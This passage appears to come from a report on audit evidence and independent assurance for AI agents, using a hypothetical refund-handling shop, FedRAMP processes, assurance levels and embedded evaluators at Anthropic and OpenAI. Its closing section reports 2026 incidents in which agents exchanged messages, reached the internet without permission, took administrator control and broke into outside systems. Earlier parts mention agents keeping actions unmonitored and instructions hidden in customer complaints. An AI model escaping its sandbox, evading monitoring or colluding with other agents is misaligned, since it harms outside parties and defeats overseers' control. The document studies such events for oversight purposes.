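*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) uses the term "audit package" for something narrower. It proposes a licence for AI systems in risky settings such as hospitals. A deployment gets a score from 0 to 100 for each of risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. In the standard case, it receives a licence only if every score reaches the threshold for that country and use.

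To record how the decision was made, the package contains the applicable policy version, a description of the deployment, a list of all the evidence, the test results, the five scores, the decision, and hashes of everything. Before any scoring, software checks that each required kind of evidence is present and consistent. If something is missing, the software refuses the licence or passes the case to a person. The shop could run the same check on its own packages, using the table above as the list of required evidence.

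Suppose the shop had made such a package on 28 February, the day before it switched to model B. The package would preserve what the shop knew when it decided to go ahead, and nobody could embellish that record later. But it would include the plan for monitoring the agent and none of the results. To answer the insurer, the shop has to add a time window, the configuration on each day of it, the traces and approvals, the changes and incidents, the counts from independent systems, and the gaps. The package must then report the status of each claim over the period instead of the decision to deploy. The February package is still worth attaching, because the insurer can compare what the shop expected of model B with what model B did.

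Saparning's paper proposes a design but doesn't test it, and some details need work. He defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet his rule approves systems with high scores. Presumably a higher risk score means lower risk. He also expects mismatched hashes to expose fake audits, but they would only expose a report that somebody altered later, not one that was false from the start.

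### From the request to the delivery

The shop can answer the insurer in nine steps.

1. Verify the requester's right. The shop calls the insurer back on the number in the policy, in case the request is a fraud, and checks that the policy covers these records.
2. Fix the scope and the time window. "Refunds above €200" could mean single payments or the total paid on an order. The shop and the insurer agree in writing to use totals, as Claim 1 does, and to date each refund by the moment its total passed €200.
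3. Preserve the records by suspending all deletion in the window. This should really happen on the day the request arrives, because a disagreement about scope can last for weeks. If the window reaches back to the oldest records the shop keeps, each day of discussion costs it the traces of about 20 large refunds.
4. Extract the records. The shop takes the list of refunds from the payment ledger, which it gets from the bank, and then looks for the trace of each one. It saves the query so that somebody else can run it again. If a language model helps to assess the entries, the shop also records the model, its prompt and exactly what it read, as Brömme advises for any agent that evaluates evidence.
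5. Reconcile the extract with systems that the agent cannot write to.
6. Redact whatever this requester has no right to see.
7. Seal the package. Software lists every file with its hash, the responsible person signs the list, and the shop deposits the list's hash with an outsider, as it does every day for the log.
8. Deliver the package through a download that only named people can open, with instructions for checking the proofs.
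9. Log the delivery, including who received which version and when. If the shop later finds a mistake, it issues a numbered correction and leaves the original alone.

Some of this work can be done in advance for people who ask often. Under FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026), cloud providers keep their evidence in online "trust centers", and an agency should not need manual approval each time it looks. The trust center records who had access and keeps summaries of those records for at least six months. Providers must also keep a snapshot of the evidence for each regular report for as long as they hold the certification. A provider that refuses an agency access must tell FedRAMP within five business days.

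The shop could give its insurer standing access to the status of its claims and its configuration records, but it would be unwise to include the traces. It could use the nine steps for those and everything else.

### The seven missing traces

The payment ledger shows 1,800 refunds above €200 between April and June. The agent's log has traces for 1,793 of them. Each trace shows an approval for the right order and amount before the payment, and every payment in the traces appears in the ledger.

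That leaves seven refunds, which the shop has to account for from whatever other records exist.

| Refund | Why there is no trace | What other records show | Claim 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four on 9 June | Logging was down for six hours | An approval for each order and amount, at least three minutes before the payment | Held |
| €265 on 23 April | A server restarted, and the gateway's numbering has a gap | An approval for the order and amount, 40 minutes before the payment | Held |
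| €310 on 12 May | Unknown | An approval one minute after the payment, from clocks that could differ by two minutes | Unresolved |
| €412 on 25 June | Unknown | No approval | Unresolved |

For five of the seven, the approvals database supplies the evidence missing from the log, and the agent cannot edit that database. This is enough for Claim 1, which concerns only whether an employee approved the total first. If the insurer asked whether the agent had read those five complaints properly, the database could not show this, because what the agent read is gone.

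The €412 refund is the most worrying one because the payment service should have refused it. If an employee sent the money by hand through the bank's website, the agent did not make the refund, the quarter has 1,799 refunds to account for, and this one does not affect Claim 1. But if the payment came through the agent's account, the limit failed and Claim 1 is false for the quarter, however well the agent handled the other refunds. The shop would then also have to ask why the payment service refused all 40 forced requests in January but allowed this one.

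Only the bank can say which login sent the money, and it may need three weeks to answer, but the shop has only ten working days. The shop should deliver on time, mark Claim 1 "unresolved", report 1,798 refunds as supported and two as open, and give a date for the bank's answer. It should not write "99.9% compliant" because that figure, though correct, makes a possible failure of the payment limit look negligible.

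The daily match should have raised alerts about both open refunds at the time. Suppose it did, but an employee closed both alerts with the note "logging fault", and nobody retested Claim 1, although the shop's own register requires a retest after an unapproved payment. The closed alerts belong in the package under exceptions, even though the insurer did not ask for them by name, because the insurer can learn more from them about how the shop runs its agent than from the 1,793 clean traces.

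### Redacting without breaking the proofs

The insurer doesn't need to know that a customer's son was in hospital when the heater broke, but if the shop deletes that detail from the log entry, the entry's hash changes and the proof fails. Every file in a package like Saparning's has this problem, because verifiers have to recompute the hashes from the complete files.

The solution is to hash each field of an entry separately. When the software writes an approval to the log, it adds a random value to each field, hashes the field and its random value together, and then combines the field hashes into the hash of the entry. The entry's hash goes into the Merkle tree as usual. An approval might then reach the insurer like this:

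| Field | What the insurer receives |
|---|---|
| Order | The order number and its random value |
| Amount | €340 and its random value |
| Approver | "Employee 14" and its random value |
| Time | 10:02 and its random value |
| Employee's note | Only the hash |

The insurer hashes the four visible fields, adds the supplied hash for the note, and combines all five. If the result leads to the root that the shop deposited in June, the visible fields are genuine and the hidden one has not changed since. The random value stops the insurer from guessing a short note by hashing likely phrases.

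The log has to work this way from the start, because the shop can't split an entry in November if it hashed it as a single piece in June. It can instead ask someone both sides trust to open the original, check its hash and confirm that the redacted copy differs only in the note. That works, but the insurer then has to rely on that person's word.

Redaction can also hide things it shouldn't. The shop should list each hidden field with the reason, and let an inspector read some of the originals on its premises. If 5% of the redactions were improper, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one improper one. Codes such as "employee 14" are better than blanks because the insurer can still see that one person approved 900 of the refunds.

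None of this shows that the shop handed over every refund record it should have. A Merkle proof shows only that a given entry is in the log, so the shop could provide 1,700 valid proofs and withhold the other 93 traces. To rule this out, the shop could provide all the payment entries for the quarter, including the small ones, with only the order number and amount visible. The insurer could then add up the amounts and count the large refunds itself. It would still need the bank's figures to find the seven refunds that never reached the log.

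Brömme lists as an open question how to verify selected evidence without exposing the rest. Hashing each field separately partly solves this for records with a fixed layout. It helps less with free text, where the sentence an auditor needs may be next to one that should stay private, such as a sentence about a hospital.

### Why one version will not do

| Reader | Question | What the reader needs | What the shop can leave out |
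|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Did the system meet the rules? | Documentation, claims, counts, incidents and a sample of traces | Customers' names, unless the regulator requires them |
| Customer | How did the agent treat me? | Her own messages, payments and decisions, with the reasons | Other customers, employees' names and details of fraud checks |
| Investigator | What caused this event? | Everything about a few cases, including prompts, full messages and dismissed alerts | Unrelated cases |

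An investigator looking into the €412 refund needs the customer's complete message, if the shop still has it, because a hidden instruction in it would show that the incident was an attack rather than a malfunction. Giving a regulator the complete messages in all 1,800 cases would compromise many people's privacy for little benefit. The customer needs to know why the agent refused her, but if she were also given a list of the checks that catch false claims, it would soon circulate among people who make them.

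FedRAMP has a sensible rule for that last problem. Providers must give an agency enough information to make its decision. They should describe sensitive details in general terms, but this is "not a license to exclude accurate risk information". In one of its examples, a provider should disclose that it keeps backup credentials in a fire-rated safe with limited access, but not that the safe is in the chief executive's office. The shop could likewise disclose that the agent pays some small refunds without asking for a photograph, and withhold the exact amount.

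All versions should come from one sealed set of records and cite that set's hash. Software should produce the counts in every version. If the insurer reads about seven missing traces and the regulator about five, both will reasonably wonder what else is wrong, even if someone just copied a count from an old draft.

### Packages that software can read

A package in a fixed data format is easier to check and to produce again next quarter. The best-known format for security evidence is the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which describes security controls and their assessment as structured data. Banse, Fanta and colleagues (2025), in *EMERALD*, considered OSCAL promising but found that few organisations had adopted it, especially in Europe.

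FedRAMP has the most practical experience. According to FedRAMP (2025), its final authorisations were taking more than a year at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, and automation promised for years had not materialised. Its newer process, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written description with measurements called Key Security Indicators, which providers check automatically. The process has four classes, A to D, and D is the strictest. Providers in Class C, the most common, need at least two automated methods for each indicator and must have checked the whole package within the seven days before they apply.

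In a pilot that ended in March 2026, FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions at this level. FedRAMP (2026) reports that reviews were noticeably faster with prompt access to the evidence, consistent data files, a short explanation of each piece of evidence's purpose, and a clear definition of what would count as a failure. It also helped when assessors read the code behind the automated checks. Assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deep their testing should go. FedRAMP gives no review times with these observations, so they are informed impressions. They match what one would expect, and three of them require almost nothing of the shop.

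In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that providers with older certifications also convert their documents to machine-readable form. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) acknowledges that a significant majority of comments expressed deep concern about the complexity of doing this after years of manual work. FedRAMP then limited the full requirement to Class D, with an expected deadline of 1 November 2027 or later for services that already have a certification. Providers in the other classes may deliver most of their material as structured text, but no longer as Word or Excel files. FedRAMP named the OSCAL Foundation as a partner for templates but declined to dictate a format or build the software. An operator just setting up its agent's records can avoid this conversion by using structured data from the start.

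By November 2026, 20x had moved only slightly beyond the pilot. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to meet all the final Class C rules, after 26 companies had received limited pilot certifications. Nearly 100 were in the pipeline. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* counts seven certifications in the entry-level Class A and none yet under the full rules in Classes B and D. FedRAMP believes that agencies already use the pilot products widely, but admits that it lacks the data to show this. There is fair evidence, then, that companies can produce such packages and that reviewers can work with them, but it is unknown whether agencies make better decisions as a result.

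EMERALD, a European research project on cloud certification, aims to keep a certificate's status up to date automatically. Its software collects evidence from a service's infrastructure, code, documents and data, and links it in a graph. It then compares each measurement with a target. For example, it can check every five minutes whether a service uses version 1.2 or later of an encryption protocol. If a result misses its target, the software records a minor or major deviation, and the certificate's owner has to act.

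Two of the project's ideas would suit the shop. EMERALD defines its measurements independently of any one standard, so that a single result can serve several certifications. The shop could use one reconciled list of refunds for its insurer, its auditor and a regulator. Banse and colleagues are also exploring a way for the source of each piece of evidence to send a signed hash directly to a separate store, without revealing the evidence. In 2025 the project had preliminary versions of its components and planned four pilots, three with cloud providers and one in finance, so the paper describes a design and has no results from use.

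All these systems deal mainly with settings and procedures. Software can read an encryption version from a server, but it can't look up whether a coffee machine was really broken. A data format doesn't help either, because a validator can confirm that the field "refunds without approval" contains a number, but not whether the correct number is 0 or 2.

### Rehearsing the request

An operator can find out whether it can deliver a package only by trying. FedRAMP learned this from a much simpler task, getting providers to answer an urgent email. After messages about an emergency directive failed to reach providers in 2025, it began testing their security inboxes every quarter. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that in the first test, on 9 March, the providers of 80% of the 635 services answered, and 93% of those met the deadline. For about one service in four, then, the answer was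 late or never came.

By the July test, the response rate had risen to 99%, according to FedRAMP (2026). Ten services failed and faced losing their certification. Practice probably helped, but July was also the first test with immediate penalties, and FedRAMP sent several reminders and asked customers to follow up with unresponsive providers. The most common mistake was using an inbox that could not receive FedRAMP's email. The tests measure only whether somebody answers, so a provider could pass them all without being able to produce any records.

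The shop's rehearsal should therefore go all the way to delivery. Somebody outside the agent's team writes a realistic request, picks a period without warning, and later tries to verify the package with nothing but the instructions inside it. Three measurements are worth keeping. Suppose the shop rehearsed in March and again in September:

| Measurement | How to count it | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|
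| Time to delivery | Working days until the recipient has a package that opens and passes its checks | 17 | 8 |
| Completeness | Required items that are present and usable | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Rebuilt by hand | Delivered items that somebody pieced together from emails, screenshots or memory | 4 of 11 | 1 of 14 |

In March the shop would have missed the insurer's deadline by seven working days. It can't tell from the total time what to fix, so it should also time each step. If nine of the 17 days were spent waiting for the vendor to confirm which version of the model was running, faster staff would make little difference, and the shop would need a contract clause requiring the vendor to confirm sooner.

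The finished package looks the same whether its items came from stored records or were rebuilt by hand, so the share rebuilt by hand is easy to overlook. An engineer who works out from old emails which prompt was live in April may well be right, but nobody can check the answer, and the engineer may have left by the time a real request arrives. The shop should mark such items in the package as reconstructions.

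Completeness has to be checked against something the team doesn't control. Before the rehearsal, the person who wrote the request can remove five traces from the copy of the log that the team will use. If the package doesn't report them missing, the team has checked the log only against itself. At least every other rehearsal should also cover an old period. Last month's records are nearly always available, but a request about a quarter 15 months ago tests whether the organization can still open its archived files and still has the key to check their signatures.

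## Having the evidence checked independently

The shop reports in its package that 1,798 large refunds were approved in time and two are open. The shop chose the records, ran the queries and wrote the explanations itself, so the insurer hires an auditor to find out whether someone else would have produced the same package.

### What the auditor does with a package

The auditor first checks that the package describes the agent that handles real customers. She can hash the prompt and the limit rules on the live server and compare the results with the configuration record. The model is harder to check because it runs on the vendor's computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking it with statistical signatures. The auditor could send the same borderline complaint 100 times to the model the shop tested and 100 times to the one in use. If the first grants a refund in 70 runs and the second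 in 40, they are almost certainly not the same model with the same settings.

This identifies only the model in use today. To identify the model used from April to June, she has to compare the configuration records with the hashes the shop deposited at the time and with the vendor's invoices, which the shop did not write.

Next she repeats some of the tests, which she picks herself. Resending the 40 forced requests to the payment service takes an afternoon. Checking Claim 2 takes longer. Suppose the shop's reviewers found 12 errors in their latest sample of 2,000 decisions. The auditor rereads 200 of the 1,988 decisions they passed, without seeing their notes, and finds 4 more errors. The reviewers then probably missed about 40 errors in the full sample, so the error rate is nearer 2.6% than 0.6%.

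The auditor also talks to staff. In the shop's package, an employee closed two alerts about large refunds with the note "logging fault". She asks what the employee looked at before writing that, asks a colleague the same question separately, and has one of them handle a new alert while she watches. Evaluators of AI companies depend on such conversations too. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

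The hardest task is finding what the shop left out. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend random samples of logs, comparisons between a company's public and private documents, and protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. They also recommend compute accounting, which means checking whether a developer's known models account for all the computing power it uses. An auditor can similarly compare the shop's log with the vendor's bill. If the log contains 60,000 cases and the vendor charged for roughly 66,000, then something is running that isn't in the package, such as the back-office copy with the €5,000 limit.

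Before she finishes, the shop may correct factual errors in her draft. She keeps its objections on file so a reader can see what the shop disputed and how she responded.

### Why a sample of 60 is not enough

An auditor with little time might pick 60 of the 1,800 payments at random from the bank's ledger and look for their traces. Seven traces are missing. Each of the seven payments has a 1,740 in 1,800 chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of including at least one is about

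1 − (1,740/1,800)^7 = 21%

Nearly four in five auditors who each checked 60 payments would find every trace complete. An auditor would need to check 626 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. A sample of 60 has a 1 in 30 chance of including the unapproved €412 refund.

The result is worse if she picks the 60 cases from the agent's log, which an operator might suggest because the log is easier to search. The missing traces aren't in the log, so she has no chance of finding one however many cases she reads.

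Matching the whole ledger with the whole log finds all seven, so the auditor should sample only what a script can't check, such as whether employees read the cases they approve. If they approve a fifth of requests without opening the file, 60 randomly chosen approvals will almost certainly include several of those unread cases. Full reconciliation covers only the accounts she knows about, so she should ask the bank, and not only the shop, for a list of them.

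### Who pays, who chooses and what happens after a refusal

The shop's auditor works for the insurer, which loses money if she is too lenient. Few AI evaluators are in this position. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for outside assessments. They warn of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, and believe this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract, or for access to the next model, still has a reason to be.

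Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those levels, because there are so few frontier developers. They list insurers, regulators, large customers and an industry levy as other sources that could fund audits, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well each works.

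Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start. Auditors would then no longer depend on the company they audit for payment, but they would not be independent of the industry as a whole unless someone outside it decided who gets the work.

Expertise is another constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI for outside bodies, and many experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and require a cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor. If these rules would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone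 else's lead.

An auditor who works permanently at a company learns which reports nobody reads and which employees to ask, but she also gets to know the people she is judging, which can make her less independent. An auditor who visits once a year is more independent but knows the company less well. The audit firm can get some of both advantages by keeping continuous access to the records and rotating its auditors every few years, although each new auditor will need months to learn what the last one knew.

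Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they want a fair way to settle disputes. Accountants are usually more cautious, and qualify their conclusion or decline to give one when they can't get the evidence. Suppose the shop won't let the auditor interview the employee who closed the alerts. She can't conclude that Claim 1 failed, but she can decline to call it supported and give the shop's refusal as the reason. If the shop hides a customer's medical details but offers a redacted entry whose hash matches, it has a good reason for hiding them and has given her another way to check.

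The AI Evaluator Forum, founded by eight organisations in the United States and Britain in December 2025, has since issued a standard, AEF-1, that covers part of this. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. They say it requires that payment not depend on results, that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and that evaluators choose their own methods and metrics. The forum recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts, so it binds only those who adopt it. It also concerns the conditions under which evaluators work, so an evaluator could comply fully and still do the work badly.

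Governments are also writing guidance. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's time and access largely determine what they can detect. Brundage and colleagues therefore divide audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026, with "very high uncertainty" about the costs.

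| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
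| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, safety cases, decision records, interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled, lasting concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
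| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verified hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An assurance level describes how much to trust an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and some professions wouldn't call this an audit, as Brundage and colleagues admit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

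The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because audits at the first two levels mostly find mistakes, while audits at the last two also check for lies. The shop's audit resembles a very small AAL-2 audit. The auditor sees direct evidence and talks to staff, but she might well miss the deception if two managers had agreed on a story about the €412 refund and altered the approvals database to match.

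Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. But the paper openly states that AAL-4 was infeasible at the time of writing and AAL-3 very difficult at best, and its lists of what each level misses are the most useful part of the scheme.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The main development since January is that outside evaluators have begun working inside the developers' offices. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that outsiders have too often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Severe problems may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everything, and an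 evaluator can't learn about these procedures by questioning a model.

OpenAI tried an early form of independent checking when METR and Redwood Research tested its internal monitoring. Each group sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers were accompanied on site and used devices that never left the premises. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't say what OpenAI had redacted, and they hadn't verified its repairs.

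On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching pledge of "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

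Anthropic reserves this access for the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published their own terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) collects further details of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

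| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI is told first |
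| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | OpenAI approves the team, and nothing about internal-only models may appear in public |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | The first phase covers one training run, and the second assessment has only preliminary agreement |
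| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio quotes Von Arx's complaint that nobody has access to the Slack where OpenAI staff talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks its partners are credible, but he concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised, which is hard to dispute given the published terms.

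Two of the restrictions matter more than the missing Slack account. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can therefore keep an awkward remark out of the report, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a larger gap, because Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to come from internal use. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them even though the public won't.

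Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. It will report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions. If OpenAI refuses three requests that all concern the same model, readers learn something even without results. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers. By the accountants' definition, an engagement that serves only the company under examination isn't assurance, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

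Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team also doesn't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or end the visit.

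Another difference is scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security executive Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something unreviewed. That seems likely, and it is a reason to read METR's findings as covering only the areas it reviewed and to ask for a list of the others.

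None of these arrangements reaches AAL-3, which would require full access to every model and authority to examine anything. METR's work at Anthropic is closest to AAL-2, though its standing access goes somewhat beyond that level. The OpenAI pilots combine some of AAL-2's access with a scope and length nearer to AAL-1. If this reading is right, AAL-2 arrived a few months later than the January estimate, and AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027.

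### Automated auditors

People can't recheck hundreds of agents every time a model changes, so researchers have begun to automate parts of the work. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts with RepoAudit, an agent that checks program code and reports defects. A company might use these reports to decide whether to accept a change to its software. The paper examines whether the company can still rely on RepoAudit after the agent's vendor or settings have changed.

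Their software keeps the evidence about RepoAudit separate from the policy that defines what is good enough and from the program that compares the two. Each piece of evidence carries a record of the model, prompt and other settings that produced it. If the current settings differ, the program rejects the evidence and returns "inconclusive". The policy then determines whether to block the software change or allow it as a recorded exception.

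The policy can also mark parts of a claim as mandatory, so that if one of them fails, the whole claim fails regardless of its average score. Under the group's earlier scoring method, a high score on one part could mask a failure in another. Mandatory parts prevent this, but only if someone remembers to mark them.

The researchers ran RepoAudit 80 times on a small test problem, 40 times with each of two OpenAI models. They then applied a stricter policy to the same evidence, which changed the result from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". Changing the model made the result "inconclusive", as it should. The slowest of three policy updates took 1.1 milliseconds. Updating 1,000 separate contexts took at most 1.62 seconds, within the 5-second limit the researchers had set beforehand.

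These times are only for recalculating 1,000 copies of the same evidence on one computer. Lupo and colleagues did not test whether RepoAudit finds defects correctly, and they acknowledge that their program can't correct a wrong finding in the evidence it receives. Recalculation was probably never the slow step. When the shop switched to model B, such a program could have marked Claim 2 "inconclusive" in a millisecond, but the reviewers would still have needed weeks to judge enough new refunds.

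*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) discusses agents that employees build without engineers. Its example is an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When somebody asked how anyone would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew.

Their remedy is a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that must hold before people use the agent. The agent's sources must be reachable, its tools must work, its output must contain the required fields, and it must have an owner. Their prototype auditor is a customised version of ChatGPT that reads a description of the agent and any evidence supplied, writes a contract and reports which conditions fail. It has to separate confirmed findings from risks and unknowns, so that it doesn't report settings as checked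 when it wasn't given them.

The prototype gave the expected answer in all six test scenarios. In four of them, something was broken, such as a missing source document or an agent without an owner, and the prototype judged the agent not ready. In the other two, it correctly reported that the evidence was insufficient. But Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers. None of the scenarios describes a healthy agent, so an auditor that never declared any agent ready could have made the right decision every time. Levy and Berger call the test an initial check of feasibility and give no estimate of false alarms or missed faults.

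An automated auditor needs testing for the same reasons as the agent it checks. The vendor can change the model behind it, or a tool it uses can fail, and the auditor may still produce fluent reports. It can also share the agent's weaknesses. If a customer hides an instruction in a complaint and the agent follows it, an auditor built on the same model might follow it too.

Levy and Berger plan to study fixed test suites for the auditor. The shop could start with 60 old packages, 30 sound and 30 with a planted fault, and run them again after every change to the auditor. If the auditor catches all 30 faults, the shop can be 95% confident that it catches more than about 90% of similar faults. The sound packages show how often it raises false alarms. For Claim 1, an ordinary script is better because anyone can read its rules and it gives the same answer every time.

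### Paperwork and false confidence

These checks could still produce little more than paperwork. Writing about audits in general, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations learn to make themselves easy to audit, and that auditors come to examine the systems that control the work instead of the work itself. He concluded that such audits reassure people without giving them much of the information they wanted.

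A ready-made audit package is open to this objection because once software fills in all 14 items automatically, the shop can deliver a complete package every quarter without anybody understanding the agent. With the two closed alerts, for example, the monitor worked, an employee responded and the system stored a note, but nobody had looked for the money. A checker who asked only whether the shop handles its alerts would still have passed it.

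The safeguards that answer the objection all rely on evidence that the operator can't write: the bank's ledger, faults that the auditor plants, and tests that she chooses after the shop has finished preparing. It also helps if the insurer pays her, though that changes her motives and not her skill. She can also ask when a finding last led the shop to pause the agent, lower a limit or delay a new model. If no report has led to a change in three years, either the agent is remarkably good or nobody acts on the reports.

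Hashes, signatures and standard data formats don't answer Power's criticism, because a meaningless record can have all three. More frequent reporting doesn't answer it either, and may only produce more paperwork. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Such a body would help if its inspectors repeated some of the audit work, but if they only read the auditors' files, they would add another layer of the checking that Power criticised.

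Some questions, such as whether employees think about a case before they approve it, can't be checked against an outside record. Planting errors to see whether employees catch them gives only part of the answer. For days without planted errors, the auditor may have to leave the question unanswered, even if the form has a field for it.

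## What investigators could establish from agent records in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 show how much people can learn about agents from their records. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

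| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April, plus one case in January |
| Developer notices | 19 July, and makes the connection on 20 July | 11 August | By 30 July, and in August for the January case |
| Developer tells others | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | The Australian government on 10 September | The public on 30 July |
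| Who wanted answers | OpenAI, which invited METR and Redwood Research | A government review and a parliamentary committee | Anthropic, and later the same committee |

These are serious, publicised incidents at two of the largest developers, so they can't show how often ordinary agents misbehave or how good ordinary records are. Both companies probably also keep far more detailed records than most operators.

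### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

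Staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, which the on-call staff advised did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents had a message board or understand what it meant.

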